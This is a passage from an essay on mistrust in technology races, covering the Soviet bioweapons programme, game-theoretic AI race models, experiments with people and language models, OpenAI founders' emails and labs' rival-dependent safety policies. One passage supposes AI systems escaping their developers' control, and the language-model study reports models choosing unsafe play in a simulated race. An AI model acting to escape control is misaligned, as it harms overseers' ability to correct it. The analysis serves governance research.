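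Mistrust cannot have started the Soviet programme, which dates from 1928, when no other country had one. The expansion also had influential backers with their own reasons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet science was far behind. According to former colleagues, he said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare, was defending his programme against officers who thought it useless. Soviet planners were also preparing for a possible war with China.

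Zilinskas describes distrust of Nixon's order as an important factor. But in his closing list of six reasons for the decision, he mentions the supposed American programme only as an argument scientists used to win over the Politburo, the country's ruling committee. Ovchinnikov may have used this argument mainly as a pretext. But it was useful to him only because generals and politicians were ready to believe it, so the suspicion could still have been a real motive for them.

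The belief was tested directly in December 1991, when a Soviet delegation that included Alibek visited former weapons sites in the United States. Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, had told one member to bring back evidence that the Americans were making weapons. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, a colonel tasted a suspicious grey powder and found it was road salt. In Arkansas, another officer stopped the bus to climb a water tower. Alibek returned convinced that the American programme was over. Kalinin and a colleague then attached a summary to the delegation's report claiming that the visit had proved the opposite, and military officials recommended that Soviet research continue. Alibek came to believe that the most senior officials had known the truth all along, though he inferred this without having seen it in their files.

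Western governments were right to suspect that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. After an outbreak of anthrax near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials suspected a weapons accident, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1989 a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British governments demanded in 1990 that it end, but Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo records show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992 and ordered the work to stop. But the officials who had run it kept their posts, talks on inspections collapsed in 1996, and Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

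The United States did not respond to this violation by restarting its own offensive programme. American planners had long doubted the military value of biological weapons, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It could hold back even when almost certain that the Soviet Union was cheating, because it did not think the cheating would bring a decisive advantage. Groves, by contrast, had thought even a small chance of a German bomb too dangerous to ignore.

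## Models of AI races from 2013, and the experiments of 2026

In the weapons programmes of 1939 to 1992, fear, money and technology all changed together, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. In a mathematical model, a researcher can change one and hold the others fixed, but has to assume how the competitors reason. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the best-known model of an AI race, and a journal version followed in 2016. Later work has extended the model and disputed one of its main conclusions.

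### The model of 2013

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *x*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The danger depends only on the winner's precautions. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

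If *μ* is large, skill decides most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If *μ* is small, a team can overtake nearly any rival by taking more risk.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*, or how bad the team thinks it would be for a rival to win safely. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The quantity 1 − *e* is the same as *v* in the earlier example, and a low value could likewise reflect mistrust or self-interest.

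Armstrong and colleagues look for the game's equilibrium and suggest that teams could reach it step by step, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others. The result depends on what the teams know about capability.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper describes this as close to the real state of AI research at the time, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the team gains *se* whenever the cut turns a loss into a win. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, in which case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*,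 which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the least capable teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader chose more safety than that, the second team would find it worth the danger to cut precautions and overtake it. In all three cases *s* cannot go above 1.

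Averaging the winner's risk over all possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster. For two teams, the formulas come to:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − *μ*/(2*e*) if *μ* < 2*e*, otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − 2*μ*/(3(1 + *e*)) if *μ* < 1 + *e*, otherwise (1 + *e*)²/(3*μ*²) |
| Everybody's | 1 − *μ*/(3*e*) if *μ* < *e*, otherwise 1 − *μ*/(3*e*) + (*μ* − *e*)³/(3*eμ*²) |

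With *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2, disaster is impossible if the teams know nothing, but its probability is 33% if they know their own capability and 42% if they know each other's too. Other values give a less tidy picture:

| Teams | *μ* | *e* | Know nothing | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
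| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Extra teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

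### If the teams misjudge each other's precautions

No team in this model is wrong about a rival's safety, because in equilibrium each team responds to what the others are actually doing. Even when team A cannot see team B's capability, it knows how B's precautions depend on that capability. The model therefore includes mistrust of intent, as one possible source of enmity, but not mistaken beliefs about a rival's competence.

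The paper does not explore such mistakes, but its set-up is enough to work out what they would do. Take two teams that know nobody's capability, and suppose A believes that B has chosen a safety level *b*, which is lower than A's own. A's best choice is then:

*s* = [*μ* + *b* + 2(1 − *e*)*b*]/3

A low *b* reduces A's own safety in two ways. First, a careless B will have a higher score, so A is less likely to win and has less to lose by making its own victory riskier. The *b* standing alone represents this effect. Second, A gets less from a victory by a careless B, which the last term represents. That term vanishes when *e* is 1, because A then sees no value in B's success.

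Suppose *e* is 0, so that neither team minds who wins, and *μ* is 1. If the teams judge each other correctly, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. If each believes the other's safety level is 0.5, each lowers its own to 0.83, and the probability of disaster rises from zero to 17%. Because the teams have no conflict of interest, this risk comes entirely from their false beliefs. If A then learned that B's real level was 0.83, A would return to complete safety. But if each keeps estimating the other's safety at three-fifths of its real level, both stay at 0.83, because three-fifths of 0.83 is 0.5.

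The same mistake matters less between enemies. With *e* and *μ* both at 1, teams that judge each other correctly choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that wrongly believes its rival has chosen 0.25 lowers its own level only to 0.42, because it would have raced hard anyway.

Conversely, a team that believes its rival is careful can be more careful itself. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion about AI firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a model from the University of Chicago in which one firm's credible commitment to caution slows the others.

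The 2013 model shows why the commitment has to be credible. With *e* and *μ* still at 1, both teams begin at a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Team A then binds itself to complete safety.

| | B's safety level | A's chance of winning | Probability of disaster | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes no commitment | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| A commits and B believes it | 0.82 | 33% | 12% | 0.33 |
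| A commits and B does not believe it | 0.50 | 12.5% | 44% | 0.125 |

A benefits from committing to caution if B believes the commitment, even though A then wins less often, because B no longer needs to take as much risk to stay ahead. A commitment that B disbelieves halves A's expected payoff, so A has no selfish reason to be the careful one if it expects B to doubt it. Mistrust can therefore contribute to racing even when both sides know their own plans.

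### Is it dangerous to know a rival's capability?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information is a hazard, since the danger tends to grow as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. But in their results for *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams that know each other's capability are safer than two that know only their own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the exception is wider than this. They dropped the assumption that the higher score always wins, because research involves luck. In their model of two states, a state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is about 2.718. They call *m* the *decisiveness* of the race. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance, and a lead of 0.5 gives a 95% chance.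 If *m* is infinite, the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

Learning a rival's capability then has two opposing effects. The states may discover that they are far apart, in which case the laggard has little to gain from skipping precautions and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. Or they may discover that they are close, and drop precautions to get in front. The second effect is stronger only when small leads matter a lot. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, open knowledge of capabilities is riskier than secrecy when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. Even in the extreme case, secrecy is not always much safer. For the same *μ* and enmity, the 2013 formulas give a probability of disaster of about 49% whether capabilities are known or secret.

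In both papers' models, states are at least as safe when they don't know even their own capability as when they know it. This has little practical use, since developers can't forget what they have learned about their own work. The practical dispute is over how openness between rivals affects safety, which depends on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because developers then understand how resources turn into results. This may describe companies that expect bigger training runs to yield better models, though nobody has measured decisiveness (*m*) for AI.

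They offer some history in support. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results openly. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the Americans were hurrying. However, the United States had also entered the war by then, so the narrower estimates were not the only change.

Four other cases illustrate the effects of large and small gaps between rivals, and of secret and public capability. One, treated as a secret race with a large gap, is the American response to supposed Soviet missile superiority, in which the state that believed itself behind took risks. But the Americans were wrong about who was ahead. States in the model may be uncertain but are not systematically deceived, so the missile gap is better evidence for the effects of misperception than for this account of private information.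 The space race after Sputnik fits the model more easily, because it was a close race in which one side's public success made the other speed up.

Neither side of this dispute gives a reason to hide safety practices. The information that Armstrong and colleagues consider hazardous is about capability, and Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss information about capability. A company may hurry if it learns that its rival is further along, but it has less reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is more careful than it had thought. By the formula for misjudged precautions, the effect of learning about a rival's safety depends on whether the company had overestimated or underestimated it. Learning that the rival is less careful than expected would make matters worse.

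Companies may find it difficult to reveal their precautions without revealing their models' capabilities. If a company publishes tests of whether its model could help someone design a weapon, competitors learn both how well the model performs and how carefully the company checked it. An inspection scheme that confirmed precautions and kept progress confidential would, in principle, avoid this problem.

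Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This probably fits AI better, since a company that comes second still trains and releases its systems. If the two sides contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows any capabilities, each side's safety level falls to 55% of what it would otherwise have been. Each side's precautions still slow it down just as much, but they provide only half of the protection.

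### When a lagging state gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race in which two states learn about a technology over time, by chance and at different rates. In each period, a state can wait to understand the technology better, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use a more powerful version that is more likely to cause a disaster for both.

The lagging state gambles on a risky version if enmity is high and it is close enough to the leader to have a real chance of winning with it. If enmity is only moderate, or the state is too far behind, it holds off unless it catches up. The paper compares this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level can hope to win honestly and those far behind give up, but a runner who is a moderate distance behind knows that cheating is the only way to win.

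When enmity is high, the shared danger can therefore fall if a capable state that is behind catches up. This is nearly the opposite of the finding that rivals who know each other's capability are in most danger when they are level. Much of the difference is probably due to whether the model lets states wait. A level state that can wait has a fair chance of winning later with a safer version, whereas in a single round it can only get ahead by dropping precautions. Which model fits better depends on whether AI developers think they can risk waiting.

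The model also allows mistrust of a rival's competence to be a separate motive. A state may use a risky version early, partly to stop its rival from using an even more dangerous one. Its suspicion is accurate in this case, because the rival would cut corners. A trailing state's willingness to gamble can also push the leader to take more risk, even if the leader would otherwise have waited.

### An experiment with people

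All of these models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han released in July 2026, tested how people behave in a similar game. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

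In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more at once:

| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. A winner or tied player, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

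Whether racing left both players much worse off depended on the maximum risk. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. Players also had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe just once, because that was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a single Unsafe choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback.

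Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how often they did so.

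The researchers added the 10% version after seeing early results. Participants in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that people respond to risk when the difference in risk is large enough. But the groups differed in nationality. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 people in the 10% version and 24 of the 105 in the 60% version. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once the regressions controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics.

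Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The most robust was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players who had just chosen Safe and were roughly level with their rival, the coefficient in the fullest regression was about 0.6, equivalent to an increase of about 80% in the odds of choosing Unsafe. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

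The size of this effect is uncertain. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the larger figure may therefore come from pairs in which both people played Unsafe throughout, for reasons unrelated to each other's moves.

The finding in the title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. The effect was barely significant, and it lost significance when the regression left out the player's first move. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the relationship disappeared or reversed. Falling behind seems to have led some careful players to take risks, but it does not explain Unsafe play in general.

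The researchers also simulated a population of players who imitated successful strategies. At a maximum risk of 10%, the simulation favoured always choosing Unsafe. At 60%, it favoured starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival, and at 90%, starting with Safe and then copying the rival. The simulation matched the participants' behaviour best when it included a lot of randomness. The simulation shows that copying a rival's recklessness can succeed, but gives little evidence that these participants used that strategy.

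The experiment is weaker evidence about mistrust than its subject suggests. Participants could see their rival's previous move, progress and accumulated risk, so they had little hidden conduct to suspect. If a rival won and then suffered a setback, the loser was no worse off, so participants had no reason to fear a careless rival's victory more than a careful one's. A rival's Unsafe choice mattered because it was faster, and participants had no grounds for the kind of mistrust of competence that matters for AI.

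First moves are the most likely to reveal suspicion, because players had not yet seen how their competitors behaved. Many participants opened with Unsafe, but they could have done so because it paid more. A survey afterwards asked whether they had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often. The answers might have helped to separate suspicion from the wish to win, but the regressions do not use them. A better test would hide rivals' precautions, make a disaster harm everyone, and ask players before each move what they expect their rivals to do.

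### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), whose co-authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, reported results from the same game with language models in place of people. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against copies of themselves. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83% for Google's three Gemini models. Each model kept to a fairly narrow range of behaviour, while the human participants varied widely.

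OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54% against 56%, but it responded to its rival differently. The researchers trained a statistical program to predict each player's next choice and measured how much the program relied on different facts. The rival's previous move made up 48% of that reliance for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was similar to people, at 51%. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 43%, but its rival's last move mainly indicated which version of the game they were playing, because Opus 5 and the copy it played against both nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and Safe when it was high.

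Language models may also understand such a game poorly. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tried.

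In the models tested with both prompts, Unsafe play was between 50 and 98 percentage points higher when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious. Among people, attitude to risk had made almost no difference. A language model's Unsafe play in this game may therefore reflect its instructions more than any judgement about its rival.

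## AI companies that mistrusted other AI companies, 2015 to early 2026

The players in these experiments could see each other's last move. OpenAI's founders had much less information when they judged Google and DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Even so, the founders' emails from 2015 to 2018 show a good deal of fear, mixed with ambition and worries about money.

The emails became public largely because Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI published some itself in March and December 2024. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) described exhibits emerging piece by piece once the trial had begun. Both sides had an interest in which emails the public saw, so the collection may be unrepresentative. But the people who wrote them did not yet know how OpenAI would turn out, which makes the emails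 better evidence of motive than the founders' later statements.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He gave no reason for singling out Google. A month later he proposed a lab that would treat safety as "a first-class requirement" and whose technology would belong to a foundation.

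In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is mistrust of DeepMind's intent, since he feared its success. But he wrote it in a reply about salaries, in which he urged OpenAI to pay whatever it took to get the best researchers. A founder who only wanted to win might have given the same advice. Three days earlier Musk had written that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

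OpenAI's founders also tended to interpret DeepMind's conduct uncharitably. Hours before OpenAI's public launch in December 2015, Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff to try to kill the company, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. In 2018 Greg Brockman, another founder, remarked in passing that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had created the Partnership on AI "to steal OpenAI's thunder". The Partnership brings companies and others together to promote responsible AI. Brockman may have had reasons he did not give, but without them the remark looks like worst-case attribution, in which even a rival's cooperative step is held against it.

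The founders wrote much more about who would control AGI than about DeepMind's safety precautions. Brockman did complain of a "fig leaf" of safety work at other institutions but did not name them. Making safety precautions easier to take would therefore have done little to calm their fears about control.

Suspicion also made OpenAI plan to be less open. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that sharing AI research freely could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, partly agreed. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open research might help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware, so OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal. Greater secrecy would also make it harder for others to check OpenAI's own precautions.

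In 2017 OpenAI's founders began to suspect one another. That July, Musk forwarded a news story about China's AI ambitions and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project. In the negotiations that followed, Musk wanted initial control of the new company. Sutskever and Brockman replied that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator himself. In the same email, which an online archive called The Tech Emails Files lists among the trial's exhibits, they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the talks. Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying, and he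 left the board in February 2018.

### Fear, ambition and money

Money does not explain well why researchers joined OpenAI at the start. In early 2016 its standard offer was a $175,000 salary plus a $125,000 bonus or the equivalent in stock, while one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. But by September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had admitted letting the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

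OpenAI's need for capital was also growing. Altman asked Musk in February 2016 for $20 million a year for three years, according to The Tech Emails Files. In July 2017 Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. Six months later Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". A company would have needed to raise money on this scale whether it feared Google or only wanted to beat it.

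Even so, the fear was probably real. Sutskever and Brockman said they would give up their equity and personal control to keep working with Musk, but they refused to give him lasting control over AGI, even at the risk of losing their richest backer. This would be odd if the talk of dictatorship had been only a pretext, although refusing Musk also preserved their own influence. Fear of Google helped to start OpenAI, but ambition and the need for capital explain more of its later development.

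The founders also said there was a limit to what they would risk. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed to convey a "better red than dead" outlook, because it would not matter who won if everyone died. The phrase reverses "better dead than red", the Cold War slogan that Hendrycks and colleagues later used as a warning. In the 2013 race model's terms, he was promising to keep enmity well below 1. However, the same email proposed a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

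### The companies founded by people who left OpenAI

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with several other former OpenAI employees. No comparable collection of their emails is public, so explanations of why they left OpenAI rely mainly on what they said afterwards. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that the group had left because it opposed commercial products or OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things, and that people with their own vision should pursue it with colleagues they trust. His account suggests that the group mistrusted OpenAI's leadership, but he gave it about four years after leaving, when he ran a competitor and had good reason to present the split as principled.

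Anthropic made its case for working at the frontier in a 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company warned that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy AI. It also argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because some dangers appear only in those models and some safety methods work only on them. That argument would hold even if every other developer were careful.

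Anthropic's early conduct gives its stated motives some support. It trained a first version of its model, Claude, in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By its own account, Anthropic chose to use the model for safety research rather than release it, which sacrificed an early lead. But its restraint did not keep a similar product from the public for long. ChatGPT opened up the market, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

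xAI is a less clear case, because it served two motives Musk had held for years, his fear of AI and his wish to run the company that built it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and registered a new AI company. He complained that Google's co-founder Larry Page had not taken AI safety seriously and that OpenAI had become closed and profit-seeking. When he launched xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so he would build it himself. Altman had put almost the same argument to him in 2015.

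Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. They promised to build only a safe superintelligence and to protect that work from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. They named no rival, though the promise implies that other companies lacked this protection. But when Sutskever left OpenAI, he said he was confident it would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. He had doubted Altman's judgement in 2017, but that was seven years earlier. Mistrust is a plausible reason for founding the new company, but there is less public evidence for it than in the case of OpenAI's founding.

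Doubts about one developer thus helped to produce several more developers. In the 2013 race model, extra teams usually increase the danger, although a new company could still reduce it if it were much more careful than the others and they followed its example. Each group of founders could sincerely believe that their company would do this, but its rivals mostly saw it as another competitor.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

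Developers later wrote their doubts about rivals into their safety policies. These policies list dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards that a model with those capabilities should have.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for the possibility that another company develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The rule covers systems with High capability, which would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, or Critical capability, which would open up a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires in that area. It must meet three conditions:

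- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions do not apply to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a release without OpenAI announcing it.

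In May 2026, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The same day, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. That document's rules for accepting risk do not mention rivals' safeguards.

Google DeepMind's version is looser. In a post about an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, because one company's protections achieve much less if others do not adopt them. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), version 3.1 of April, lets the company consider other public models when it decides whether one of its own is too easy to misuse. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company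 can also judge its security against theft adequate if it matches that of comparable models. The framework does not require Google DeepMind to stay stricter than its rivals or to announce that it has relied on their weak protections.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had never been completely firm, because Anthropic could revise it and had said it might do so if rivals did not accept similar limits. Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer commits to following alone.

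Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these roughly as models able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model. | It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its significant lead. |
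| It has strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. | It will delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk. |

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply. If it cannot tell how advanced or how careful its competitors are, neither promise clearly binds it, even if it does not assume the worst about them.

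The policy requires Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that others already impose much of the risk. In such cases, Anthropic's published risk report must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors'. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, so a rival's example can raise its standards too.

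Anthropic has since softened the change without reversing it. In April 2026 it clarified that it might also pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where neither promise applies.

### How one company's relaxation could spread

Suppose two hypothetical companies, A and B, both have safeguards with a strength of 80 out of 100, and such a clause lets each relax them as long as it stays stricter than the other. If they judge each other correctly, neither can relax its safeguards. If B's safeguards were only at 60, A could lower its own to 62, but B could not use the clause to go lower because it would still be the laxer company.

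Now suppose that each company starts at 80 but sees only three-fifths of the other's protections, because much of the work is internal. Each time, it moves to 2 points above its estimate of the other:

| Step | What the company believes | Its new level |
|---|---|---|
| A relaxes | B is at 48 | 50 |
| B responds | A is at 30 | 32 |
| A responds | B is at 19 | 21 |
| B responds | A is at 13 | 15 |

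If this continues, both end up near 5, and each believes the whole time that it is the stricter company. B may also take A's first move as proof that A is reckless, when A was responding to a mistaken view of B.

OpenAI's conditions guard against much of this. Rigorous confirmation should prevent the first step, and a public explanation would give B a chance to correct A's mistake. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as confirmation, and the clause does not require it to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. Google DeepMind's wording allows a spiral even without a misreading, because two companies that don't have to stay stricter than their rivals could each point to the other's lax safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

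### The companies' defence and the critics' answer

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and the world might be less safe. OpenAI also argues that a rival's unprotected system limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the danger.

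The second argument is quite strong for misuse, because a terrorist who can get help from a careless company's model gains little from a second one. The argument is much weaker for systems that might act against their developers' wishes, because each new system adds its own danger. If two systems each had an independent 5% chance of escaping control, running both would bring the chance of at least one escape to almost 10%. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. The considerations it lists for deploying models that could automate AI research do not include other companies' weak deployment safeguards, although Google DeepMind can still cite those companies' level of security.

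Anthropic also had a reason for the change that would apply even if it trusted its rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The new version also benefits Anthropic commercially, because it leaves the company freer to keep releasing models.

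Critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI's announcement shortened the main point to "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line and sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

The companies' defence takes the rival's behaviour as given, which is its main difficulty. In the 2013 race model, a believable commitment to caution makes the rival more careful too. A company that announces in advance when it will relax its precautions makes its commitment less believable and so loses some of this effect. It may also encourage the carelessness it expects. However, some rivals might race whatever anyone else did, and an unconditional promise that nobody expects a company to keep would not reassure rivals either. A conditional promise can work well if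 companies can show each other what they are doing. Anthropic's second promise is conditional, but it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which is hard to get while companies keep so much of their work secret.

No company is publicly known to have invoked such a clause to relax its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in July. It therefore changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, but Google DeepMind would not, so Google DeepMind's silence is weak evidence that rivals' safeguards have never affected its decisions.

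## What Washington and Beijing assume about each other, and what is known

In July 2017, Musk forwarded OpenAI's other founders a news story about a plan that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, had just published. China aimed to keep up with the leading countries in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan dealt mostly with research and industry, though it also covered defence. It called for a safety evaluation system and did not set a goal of building superintelligence.

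Some prominent Americans took the plan as a bid for supremacy. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up within about three years and dominate the AI industry by 2030. The plan gave him reason to think China wanted to lead, but no evidence about how much care Chinese developers would take or whether they would stop if the Americans did.

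### What Americans assume about China

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is possible soon, that it would bring a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be. Only the last concerns a rival's conduct. Without it, a country that accepted the other three could still take its time.

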